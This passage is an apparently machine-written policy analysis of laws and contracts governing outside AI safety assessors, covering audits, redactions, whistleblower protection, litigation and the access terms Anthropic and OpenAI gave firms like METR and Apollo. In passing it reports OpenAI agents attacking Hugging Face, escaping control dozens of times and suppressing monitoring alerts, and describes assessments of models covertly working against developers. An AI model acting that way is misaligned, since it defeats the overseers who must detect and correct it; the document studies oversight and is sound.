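Under all three state laws, a large developer can face a civil penalty for failing to comply with its own framework, so an assessor's finding that staff skipped a promised test may be evidence of a violation. The developer also may not make materially misleading statements about its compliance. It could therefore commit a second violation if it announces that an outside review went well when the confidential report describes serious breaches.

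The penalties are small for companies of this size. New York and Illinois can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the EU maximum would be $600 million.

### Compulsory audits in Illinois and registered auditors in California

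SB 53 and the RAISE Act require developers to describe how they use third parties but do not require an audit. Illinois will be the first state to require one. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes.

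The company may restrict note-taking and copying, require auditors to read documents on its premises, and impose confidentiality. But the auditor's report must still say whether the company substantially complied, explain any material deviations, and assess its internal controls in detail. It must also describe the auditor's methods, the kinds of information reviewed, and any conflicts of interest. If a contract stopped the auditor from covering any of these, the company could not meet its legal duty.

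The audit covers only the Act's section on frameworks, publication and truthful statements, not its sections on incident reports and whistleblowers, although Levi and colleagues describe it as an audit of compliance with the Act's obligations. An auditor can still examine much of a company's incident response, because the company must describe it in its framework and then follow the framework. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but Brundage and colleagues found no accepted criteria detailed enough for frontier AI. Unless someone writes such criteria by 2028, the first auditors will have wide discretion.

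Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It also sends the redacted copy to the state. Even if officials ask for more, the Act entitles them only to a version with the permitted redactions. They may be able to obtain the rest through an investigation, but it would have been better to give them the full report from the start, since they are the readers best placed to act on it.

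California's two September laws regulate AI auditors but do not require anyone to hire them. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that the laws' supporters want to stop companies from being the only judges of their own technology. From 2029, only registered auditors may carry out audits that check an AI company's controls for compliance with state law. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026), AB 1405 bars them from evaluating their own earlier work. They also may not assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for its subject at the company within the past 12 months. Their reports must state the audit's limitations and whether the company followed its internal safety standards.

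SB 813 adds a voluntary tier of accredited auditors, called Independent Verification Organizations. They must satisfy the state that they can assess AI risks, and must report to it each year on their methods and any funding that bears on their independence. On 18 September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to speed up both laws and to study whether accredited auditors should work inside frontier developers. Mondaq gives both 1 May and 1 December 2027 as the date the auditor register opens, so the date needs confirming with the state.

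AB 1405 also requires auditors to keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. Many confidentiality agreements forbid this, and Illinois law explicitly lets a developer restrict which materials an auditor may retain. An auditor working under both laws might leave the documents in a locked archive at the developer and keep a legal right to retrieve them, but nobody has tested whether this would meet California's requirement.

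### What a company may remove from a published document

The three states use almost the same rule for redactions. A developer may redact a document it must publish where this is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The published version must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as possible without revealing the secret. The developer must keep the removed information for five years, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* also notes. Illinois requires it to keep the full audit report until five years after the model is no longer in use.

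The law does not let a company redact information merely because it is embarrassing or commercially sensitive. A trade secret is information that has economic value because others don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The design of a new training method could easily qualify. It would be much harder to argue that a missed safety test does, because a competitor could do little with that information except criticise the company. Illinois lets the company protect a broader category, "trade secrets and confidential business information", during the audit. A contract that also applies this broader category to the published report would allow redactions that the law does not.

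A company could meet its duty to explain redactions with a note such as "Section 4: two paragraphs on safeguards against cyberattacks, removed because they would help an attacker". Readers would learn what kind of material is missing, but not whether it would change the conclusions. No state requires anyone to say whether it would, and none requires the auditor to approve the redactions.

The EU's Code allows signatories to remove sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken their safeguards from the published versions of their reports, and it does not require them to explain each removal publicly. European readers therefore learn less about what was removed than readers in Illinois do. The EU regulator receives more information than the Illinois regulator, because companies send it their own reports without these cuts.

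### Whether employees can safely talk to an assessor

An employee who reveals confidential information to an assessor risks retaliation by the company and a claim for breach of contract. The risk of a contract claim is small if the company has authorised the interview and the employee stays within its terms. The new whistleblower laws do little to reduce either risk.

In Illinois, a developer may not punish a covered employee for reporting a concern to the state, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with power to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the Act or poses a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. California's list of recipients is similar, and neither list includes outside assessors. Both laws define a covered employee as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk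 of critical safety incidents, which may exclude an engineer who sees a safety test being faked. Other employees have to rely on general whistleblower laws.

The RAISE Act has no section on whistleblowers. New York's general law protects workers who report to a supervisor or a public body, and a private assessor is neither.

Since August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act. It protects contractors as well as employees, so an embedded assessor may qualify as a whistleblower. It also lets a company hire an outside party to run its internal reporting channel. If a developer hired its assessor to do this, employees who used the channel would be making a protected report. The same arrangement might work in Illinois, which requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal channel but does not specify who may run it.

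American federal law gives individual assessors some protection. The Defend Trade Secrets Act lets a person reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer if the sole purpose is to report a suspected violation of law. A Securities and Exchange Commission rule also forbids anyone to use a confidentiality agreement to stop a person from reporting possible securities violations to the Commission, but neither this rule nor the Act allows an assessor to give confidential information to a newspaper.

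An honest assessor will explain all this before an interview. An employee with a serious allegation should know that telling the assessor may not count as a protected report, but that also telling the attorney general probably would.

### When a court asks for the report

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the attack on Hugging Face. He alleges that the company knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" (L.A. Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). He is suing under public nuisance law and the state's Unfair Competition Law, both much older than SB 53. A company can therefore be sued over its safety processes even if it has met every deadline in the AI statutes.

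Bonta wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). His office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times. If a court counted one violation per incident, 80 incidents would bring a penalty of only $200,000, though it could count violations differently. Bonta also wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Those orders would probably hurt OpenAI more than the penalties.

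California Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI in September. His complaint says the company responded with public material, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, according to CyberScoop reporting relayed in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and was working constructively with his office. No court has yet tested the allegations.

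OpenAI signed its first agreements with embedded assessors on the day Bonta sued. He could now ask the court for anything relevant that those assessors write, and a private contract alone would not stop him. The court could limit who reads the documents, which would protect trade secrets from competitors but would not shield the company from the state. OpenAI also has to preserve relevant evidence now that the case has begun. An assessor that destroyed its notes because the contract required it could be in serious legal trouble.

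Companies sometimes try to avoid such demands by having their lawyers commission the assessment. Communications made in confidence to obtain legal advice are privileged, and documents prepared for a lawsuit have some protection. But a fact does not become privileged because someone told it to a lawyer. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on a data breach, even though the bank's lawyers had arranged for the report. The bank already had a contract with the firm for that kind of work. It had also given the report to about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant.

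An assessment meant for boards, regulators and the public would be even harder to present as legal advice. California's courts can't create a new privilege for it either, because under state law only a statute can do that. In 1996 a California appeals court refused to protect companies' critical analyses of themselves.

Illinois exempts auditors' working papers and unredacted reports in the state's possession from public-records requests, but creates no privilege against a subpoena. Starting in 2028, every large developer will have to keep a signed document listing its material failures to comply, and a plaintiff in another lawsuit could therefore request it. The exemption for employees' reports cites the wrong section of the Act, probably because of a drafting mistake, and the legislature should fix it before someone requests those reports.

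### Protected safety reports in medicine and aviation

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 lets American hospitals analyse their mistakes with much less fear of lawsuits. A hospital can send its analysis of an error to a registered patient safety organisation, and patients who sue normally can't obtain that analysis or use it in court. They can still get their medical records, and the hospital can't hide an existing record by sending a copy to the organisation. In 2017 Florida's Supreme Court ruled that a hospital could not use the Act to withhold incident reports that state law required it to keep.

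In aviation, the legal protection for a safety report depends on who receives it. Pilots and controllers can describe their mistakes to NASA, which removes names before sharing what it learns. The Federal Aviation Administration can't use these reports to punish the people who file them, except for crimes and accidents, and it usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. After a crash, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates, and no one can use its conclusions in a lawsuit for damages, although the facts it gathers are available. Airlines' own reporting programmes have weaker protection. In 2008 a federal court in Kentucky refused to recognise a privilege for an airline's internal safety reports in a case about a fatal crash.

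The case for similar protection in AI is that people write more frankly when their words won't appear in a lawsuit. Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's own disclosure that its agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, and a research report in which the company found that more capable models are harder to supervise. After seeing this, some other developers' lawyers will advise publishing less. The Capital One ruling also gives companies a reason to show a critical report to as few people as possible, which may leave out the engineers who could fix the problem. Partly for such reasons, Kolt and colleagues proposed a liability shield for companies that take part in a reporting scheme.

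The argument against a broad privilege is that there is much less independent evidence in AI cases. An injured patient has a medical record, and crash investigators have flight recorders and the power to demand documents. Someone harmed by an AI model may have only what the developer chose to record. Bonta says the true extent of OpenAI's violations is unknown because the company has not been open. A broad privilege would make evidence even harder to get, and would tempt companies to put their most damaging information into a confidential assessment.

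A narrow privilege would be worth having. It could keep interview notes and the assessor's opinions out of lawsuits for damages, while leaving logs, test results and other facts available. It should not apply to criminal cases or to problems the company knew about and failed to fix. But regulators would first need a right to the full report. If Illinois created the privilege today, the public, injured people and the state could all be left without the most important findings.

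SB 813 makes the fact that a company had an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from its model. Mondaq says this could help the company. But a company that cites its audit in court will find it hard to argue that the other side shouldn't see the auditor's findings.

### A check before signing

An assessor can test a draft agreement by asking what it would require in six situations. A lawyer should check the answers for each place where the developer and the assessor work.

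1. *The assessor finds an incident that the developer should have reported but hasn't.* The reporting duty is the developer's, but New York and Illinois accept reports from members of the public. The agreement should let the assessor go to the authorities if the developer does not report in time.
2. *A court or regulator demands the assessor's notes.* The agreement should let the assessor comply. It can require the assessor to warn the developer first, where the law allows, so that the developer can object or ask the court to limit who reads them.
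3. *The agreement tells the assessor to destroy records that a law or a court tells it to keep.* The legal duty should prevail, and the agreement should say where the records will stay.
4. *An employee reveals a violation in an interview.* Since whistleblower law may not help, the developer should promise not to retaliate, and the assessor should not have to name the employee.
5. *The law requires the report to go to the public or a regulator.* The agreement should not let the developer remove more than the law allows, and should permit the assessor's report to go to the EU's AI Office.
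6. *The developer misdescribes the findings in public.* The assessor should be free to correct the statement without revealing trade secrets.

A typical clause says that "the assessor will disclose no information to any third party without written consent and will destroy all materials within 30 days." This clause fails the first three tests outright. It fails the fifth unless the developer consents, and it fails the sixth because a correction is also a disclosure. On the fourth, it keeps the employee's name from outsiders but not from the developer, and it does nothing to prevent retaliation. Adding "except as required by law" would fix the failures on the second and third tests but not the first, because no law requires the assessor to report the incident. The exception should cover disclosures that the law permits as well as those it requires.

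## Agreeing access, independence and confidentiality

Within the law, a developer and an assessor can agree almost any terms. They have to settle what the assessor will examine, which records and people it can reach, who pays, and who decides what the report says. Until the autumn of 2026, hardly anyone outside these negotiations saw the agreed terms. One existing contract that Reuters saw could bar an assessor from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Anthropic and OpenAI have since published enough of their terms for outsiders to compare them.

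### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic named Faculty as its first embedded assessor in September, when the two companies were still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report. The planned work includes evaluating models, attacking them to find weaknesses, and judging whether they behave as intended, according to a Reuters report that NDTV carried.

On 15 October Anthropic said it was developing three tiers of access. Assessors in the first tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second see more and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require redactions, which the assessors may challenge in public. Those in the third have similar publication rights and also get access like an employee's.

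METR is in the third tier. Its team cannot see model architecture, customer data or legally privileged information. SecureBio is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic will then consider giving it more access and more freedom to publish.

Anthropic described all its partnerships except METR's as early, with less access and narrower publication rights. So in October, the assessor that Anthropic pays had weaker rights than METR, which covers its own costs. Giving a new firm a small job first is reasonable, because neither side yet knows how the other handles secrets. But Anthropic alone decides which firms get more access and broader publication rights, so a firm at the early stage has a reason to avoid annoying it. Written criteria for expanding a firm's rights, such as finishing one review without a leak,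 would help.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo has worked with OpenAI on how models change their behaviour when they know someone is testing them, and Goodfire analyses models' internal workings. The terms below come from the announcements that thezvi quotes, from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and from UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays TechCrunch's reporting. A dash marks a term missing from these accounts.

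| Term | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Monitoring and debugging of training runs |
| Length | Four months | — | Six weeks from early December | — |
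| Access | Selected models and training checkpoints, code, data, test results, monitoring records | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | A handful of models, at least one of them internal; selected tests; past transcripts; safety cases | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
| Pay | — | None, under METR's general policy | None; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | — |
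| Staff approval | — | — | OpenAI approves each person | — |
| Employee contact | Staff whom OpenAI selects; Apollo may suggest names | — | Researchers "who can provide context" | — |
| Redaction | Confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable | Confidential information | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information |
| Reporting | Two public reports | — | A public report; the full version goes to a board committee | Mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

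Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. METR may also assess the systems that monitor OpenAI's models, but METR and OpenAI had agreed to this second assessment only in principle.

Goodfire's arrangement looks the least like an outside assessment, because Goodfire writes mainly for the people whose work it examines. Thezvi compares it to contract work and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire declined. The public should not count Goodfire's work as independent scrutiny, though it may well help OpenAI build safer models.

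### Whether this is employee-level access

Critics say that Sam Altman promised assessors "employee-like access" in September and that none of the four agreements provides it. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a copy of an NPR report, quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale. She said the assessors had very narrow scopes, only two of the four seemed really able to talk to employees, and none could read Slack, the messaging service where staff discuss their work. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, adds that OpenAI set different terms for each assessor and in many cases approves the team's members. Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

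OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, wrote that the assessors would get some of the most sensitive tools and models that OpenAI's researchers use. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company also linked the agreements to the White House Accord. The Accord calls for an independent assessment of safety controls but does not mention employee-like access, so OpenAI may be meeting the Accord while falling short of Altman's promise.

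The critics are right about the promise. A lack of standards can't fully explain the limits, because Anthropic had no standard either when it gave METR access a month earlier. Still, OpenAI is letting Transluce read a model's raw reasoning and the safety case documentation, which few outside testers have seen. Six weeks of this access could reveal a lot about how well OpenAI tests its models, although it won't show whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments.

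### Scope

A developer wants a fixed list of questions so that it knows which secrets it is exposing and for how long. But OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes the company's earlier work with independent laboratories as open-ended testing, in which the laboratories used their own methods to reach a conclusion about a particular capability. An assessor wants some freedom over the questions as well as the methods, because the most important problem may be one that nobody listed.

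Apollo's scope, for example, lists four precise claims to examine: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests don't bring out subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. Each claim is specific enough that a reader can see what evidence would count against it.

OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that it had agreed to a narrower scope than METR proposed. In October METR proposed a broad survey of misalignment and, according to thezvi, asked to analyse internal incidents, giving the Hugging Face attack as an example. METR can study only one training run, but within that run it will set its own priorities and can change its methods as it learns more.

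A contract could combine a fixed list of questions with some time for leads the assessor finds during the work. Apollo's six people will spend four months at OpenAI, which is 24 person-months. If the contract reserved a fifth of that, they would have almost five person-months for questions they thought of after arriving. The developer could limit its risk by ruling out certain subjects in advance, such as model architecture. The report should list the questions the assessor could not answer, as Apollo says its reports will.

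### Access to records and systems

OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo if providing it is technically infeasible or poses a security risk, or to protect intellectual property. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable. All three reasons can be legitimate, but Apollo will struggle to tell whether OpenAI is using them honestly, since it can't read what OpenAI withholds. The third is particularly broad, as almost anything a company writes is its intellectual property.

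METR wants assessors to have much more access. In October, it said that assessors running independent experiments on unreleased models should ideally have the access to code (including training code) and infrastructure that an employee studying similar questions would typically have.

Transluce's agreement with OpenAI has the best solution so far. Transluce can ask for more access as it works, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then report publicly what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. OpenAI can still keep its secrets, but the public reporting discourages refusals. The contract could also require the developer to answer each request within, say, three working days and to give a written reason for any refusal.

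Late records can damage an assessment as much as missing ones. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack, but spent six days over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. If half of Transluce's transcripts arrived three weeks late, it would have only three of its six weeks to study them. It would be fairer to start the assessment period when the developer has delivered an agreed first set of records, and to extend it by the length of any later delay.

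### Who chooses and pays the assessors

OpenAI must approve every Transluce employee who joins the pilot, and it can screen them for security problems, confidentiality problems and conflicts of interest. A company about to show outsiders its unreleased models has good reason to check who they are, but it could use the same check to exclude its sharpest critics. Limiting vetoes to those three grounds would reduce this risk, as long as the company has to state the ground in writing and the assessor can publish how many people the company rejected.

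Payment is harder to settle. Assessments take skilled people months, and developers have the money to pay for them and the most immediate use for the results. But an assessor that depends on a developer's fees may be reluctant to lose them. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, under Anthropic's own conditions assessors should be independent of the developer, for example by holding no shares in it and receiving no funding from it. Anthropic's direct funding of Accenture is hard to reconcile with that condition.

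The best evidence on how much this matters comes from pollution control in Gujarat, a state in western India. The state required certain industrial plants to have a private auditor measure their pollution every year, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the state's pollution regulator, that changed this arrangement for some plants.

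The experiment covered 473 plants. The researchers picked 233 at random and changed three things at once: they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent engineers to repeat a random sample of their measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate readings. The other 240 plants kept hiring auditors as before.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, such as soot and dust. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that the auditors had made them up.

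Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants' emissions also fell modestly, by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other plants, presumably because the plants realised they could no longer buy a favourable report.

Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from taking the choice of auditor away from the plants and how much from the repeat measurements. A developer's safety culture is also harder to remeasure than the emissions from a chimney. AI assessors have reputations to protect, and there is no evidence that any of them has invented results. But the experiment shows that auditors chosen and paid by the company they audit can be wrong most of the time, even when the law requires the audit and the quantity is easy to measure.

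Refusing payment solves only part of the problem, because an unpaid assessor still needs an invitation. METR and Redwood said their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting their report on the Hugging Face attack were shaped by the risk of deterring developers from calling in outsiders after serious incidents. They stood by their findings, and they deserve credit for disclosing this. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know, explicitly or implicitly, that their privileged access "comes at a cost".

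Under an arrangement closer to Gujarat's, developers would pay into a common fund. Its managers would assign each developer an assessor from an approved list, pay the assessor a fixed fee, and send a second assessor to repeat a random sample of the first one's checks. A developer could still object to an assessor with a conflict of interest. Until such a fund exists, a developer that pays its assessor directly could commit in advance to the whole fee for several years, so the assessor would lose nothing in the short term by reporting bad news.

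### Supervision on site

In a pilot from 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to test OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. Both researchers had an escort on site and worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. In the October negotiations, the developers also discussed having their own employees observe embedded teams, because they feared that assessors would take secrets to rivals.

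Having assessors work on company devices is a reasonable precaution and hinders them little. Having a company observer sit beside them hinders them much more. An observer who sees which logs the assessors open and which engineers they ask for can work out what they suspect, and colleagues may hear about it before the next interview. Employees are also less likely to speak frankly with an observer in the room.

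The developer can get most of the protection it needs from software that records which files the assessors open and copy. Only the developer's security staff, and not the teams under assessment, should be able to read these records, and only when they have a specific reason to suspect a leak. Escorts could still accompany assessors in areas such as server rooms, but the assessors should have a private room for interviews and for discussing their findings.

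### Talking to employees

If an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list approaches Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI might reasonably worry that an employee will pass on a rumour as fact or reveal a training method that has nothing to do with the assessment. But as Von Arx noted, employees can point out what outsiders have missed. An employee who wants to report that a manager hid a problem will probably not do so if the company has to know about the conversation first.

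METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. Anthropic's employees may share almost anything with METR's team except customer data, legal material and model architecture. That rule is better than OpenAI's because it lists forbidden subjects instead of permitted people. An engineer can follow it without asking anyone, and it protects the company's most important secrets. A developer worried about rumours can ask the assessor to confirm what employees say before relying on it.

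OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers has made this question more sensitive. According to thezvi, all three were closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. One of them, Tomek Korbak, was OpenAI's technical contact for the two outside organisations that investigated it. The three were ostensibly dismissed for sharing information inappropriately while working with outsiders on safety. Thezvi leaves open whether this justified the dismissals, and no outsider has established exactly what they shared or what the rules allowed.

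All three regard the November agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise. Mikita Balesni, another of the three, wrote that in the week he left, outside auditors were negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access. He says he asked colleagues why the auditors had to negotiate when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. Korbak called the promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. They may well feel aggrieved, so their account needs checking, but Transluce's description of its own access supports them on this point.

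Thezvi also suggests that the dismissals could make other employees less willing to talk to assessors. Nobody has measured such an effect, but it is plausible even if OpenAI was right to dismiss the three employees. Their colleagues know that they worked closely with outsiders and lost their jobs, apparently over what they shared, and an employee who isn't sure what is allowed will find it safest to say very little.

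A general promise not to retaliate probably would not reassure such employees. The developer could give all staff a one-page list of what they may tell the assessor, and promise in writing not to discipline anyone for answering questions in good faith within those limits. If someone goes beyond the list by honest mistake, the developer could ask the assessor to delete the information instead of punishing the employee.

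### Attestation

Apollo may not publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it another way. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a weekend while a new model was running. Apollo could look for the gap in the monitoring logs. If it finds one, it doesn't need OpenAI's confirmation, although OpenAI could still ask to redact confidential details. If the logs are unclear, Apollo can ask OpenAI to attest that the system was off between certain times. OpenAI then has to confirm the statement, correct it or refuse to attest.

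Attestation is more useful than an ordinary interview note. It protects the developer against a public report based on a misunderstanding, and it gives the assessor a statement that the company will find hard to disown later. A false attestation also carries legal risk, because the American state laws prohibit materially misleading statements about some of these matters.

The procedure has two weaknesses. A company that receives a request for attestation learns that somebody talked, and if only four people knew about the monitoring gap, it can quickly guess who. A company can also attest to something narrower than what the assessor asked. If a monitoring system was off for two days, the company might confirm only that "monitoring was briefly degraded", which is true on a loose reading of "briefly".

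To protect sources, an assessor can send its requests in batches and include facts it learned from documents, so that no single request points to a conversation. The contract should set a deadline for replies, perhaps ten working days, and treat silence as a refusal. A named executive should sign each attestation. If the company will sign only a weaker statement, the assessor should be free to report that it asked for a stronger one.

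### Bans on working for rivals

One of Reuters' sources said developers would like to stop an assessor embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Even an honest assessor might ask a rival a question that reveals something about the first company.

A ban on whole organisations would make the shortage of assessors much worse. METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it is evidently not subject to such a ban. If it were, one of the two companies would have to find one of the very few other assessors with similar skills. The public would also lose the chance to have the same organisation examine both developers by the same methods.

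Restricting individuals makes more sense. The six METR employees at Anthropic could stay away from OpenAI's offices during their assignment and for a period afterwards. The length of that period should depend on what they saw and how quickly it goes out of date. A one-year ban would be severe for someone who spent six weeks reading test results. Three months might be enough in that case, but a longer ban would be fair for someone who had studied a new training method.

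The assessor also has to limit what its own staff share with each other. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to siloed within the organisation. At the most restricted end, only the researchers directly involved know about a non-public model, including which developer it belongs to, and they discuss it only by codename. A developer could reasonably make rules like these a condition of access and ask for evidence that the assessor follows them.

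### Disputes

Under Transluce's agreement, a disagreement about access or redactions goes first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI. Transluce can then take it to OpenAI's executives and to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, a board committee that is meant to oversee the company independently. Transluce can also approach the committee directly if the earlier steps don't settle the matter.

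The committee is a useful place to take a complaint because its members will also receive the unredacted report, so they can see what the dispute is about. But every step is inside OpenAI. The company has an obvious reason for this, since an outside arbitrator would be one more person who knows its secrets. For Transluce, the main problem may be time. In a six-week pilot, a dispute that spends two weeks at each of the three stages would outlast the assessment.

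The two sides could name an outside expert when they sign the agreement, before any dispute arises, and have that person sign the same confidentiality terms. The expert would decide only whether a disputed record or passage belongs to a category that the developer may withhold, and would do so within five working days. Anthropic's agreement with METR instead lets METR question a redaction publicly without revealing the redacted content. This needs no arbitrator, but readers then have to decide whether to believe METR or Anthropic.

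### Publication rights

The sharpest dispute of the autumn was over editorial control, the power to decide what a report says. Anthropic had renounced it in September, and OpenAI had agreed that assessors should have editorial independence. Yet two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as recently as 5 October both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what assessors could publish. The companies worried that findings could reveal trade secrets. By 8 October the talks between Anthropic and some assessors seemed to have progressed, according to one person.

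Anthropic replied that this description was not accurate for all of its discussions. It said that assessors it had worked with before controlled their own methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that assessors could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

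Reuters' sources were anonymous, and the two companies differed in how much they denied. Anthropic's answer partly confirms the story, because a right to approve a new firm's report is editorial control. A week later, Anthropic built the same distinction into its tiers. OpenAI denied wanting approval over full texts, but its agreement for the summer pilot had been quite restrictive. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact. The assessors could not independently disclose those redactions.

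The November terms are clearly better. Transluce has editorial control of its report and can say publicly if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. But OpenAI still bars Transluce from publishing results on models that only OpenAI's staff use.

Even without a veto, a developer can remove much of the evidence from a report. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for the conclusions of a November report, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish described that work as separate from the embedded programme.

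A good clause would give the assessor the final say over everything except a short list of categories, such as model architecture, training methods and weaknesses that the developer has not yet fixed. The phrase "other non-public information" in Transluce's terms is too broad for such a list, because almost everything an embedded assessor learns is non-public. The developer would have to mark each passage it wants removed and name the category by a set deadline. If it missed the deadline, the assessor could publish. The developer could also add a reply to contest a finding without deleting it.

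### Minimum conditions

Each assessor now negotiates these clauses separately, with a company that can choose someone else. Shared minimum terms would strengthen the assessors' position, and they have tried twice to set them.

The first is the researchers' letter of September, which more than 200 people had signed by mid-October, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Besides independence from developers' ownership and money, it calls for assessors to have control over their findings, broad access to developers, and protection from retaliation. Apollo and Transluce largely control their findings, within the limits on what they may publish. None of OpenAI's agreements gives broad access. Transluce's published list of terms has no clause on retaliation, such as a promise not to cut off an assessor's access to OpenAI's models after a critical report.

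The second is AEF-1, the minimum operating conditions that the AI Evaluator Forum publishes for outside evaluations. METR's *Careers* page lists it among the standards METR has contributed to. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its pilot in its final report, so readers can compare them with the standard. The pilot should meet the standard's guideline of 20 or more business days, since six weeks contain 30, or somewhat fewer once the Christmas holidays are excluded.

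AEF-1 is voluntary, and assessors helped to write it, so developers may regard it as the assessors' opening offer. It would still help if every assessor described its conditions under the same headings. If Apollo, METR and Goodfire did what Transluce plans to do, most of the dashes in the table above would be replaced with entries.

Assessors could also refuse any job that falls below the minimum. One assessor refusing alone would achieve little, because the developer could hire a less strict one. But very few organisations have the skills and reputation for this work, so if METR, Apollo and Transluce all insisted on the same terms, OpenAI would find it hard to replace them with anyone the public had reason to trust.

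## Reporting on several companies without identifying them

A developer that would block a critical report on itself may accept one that covers several companies without identifying which one has which problem. An embarrassing finding then does less harm to any one company, so the companies can give the assessor more freedom. METR made such an arrangement with four developers in early 2026, and got more access and editorial independence than in its earlier evaluations. However, readers learn less about each company, and it is hard to keep a company anonymous in such a small group.

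### How METR produced the Frontier Risk Report

In late 2025 METR set out to assess whether the frontier AI industry "in aggregate" poses a significant near-term risk from loss of control. It planned to assess each company as a whole and combine the results (METR, *Progress Report September-November 2025*, 2025). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI joined a pilot with an assessment window from 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) on 19 May. The report is more than 300 pages long, according to Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that helped METR negotiate the agreements.

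The pilot had five steps:

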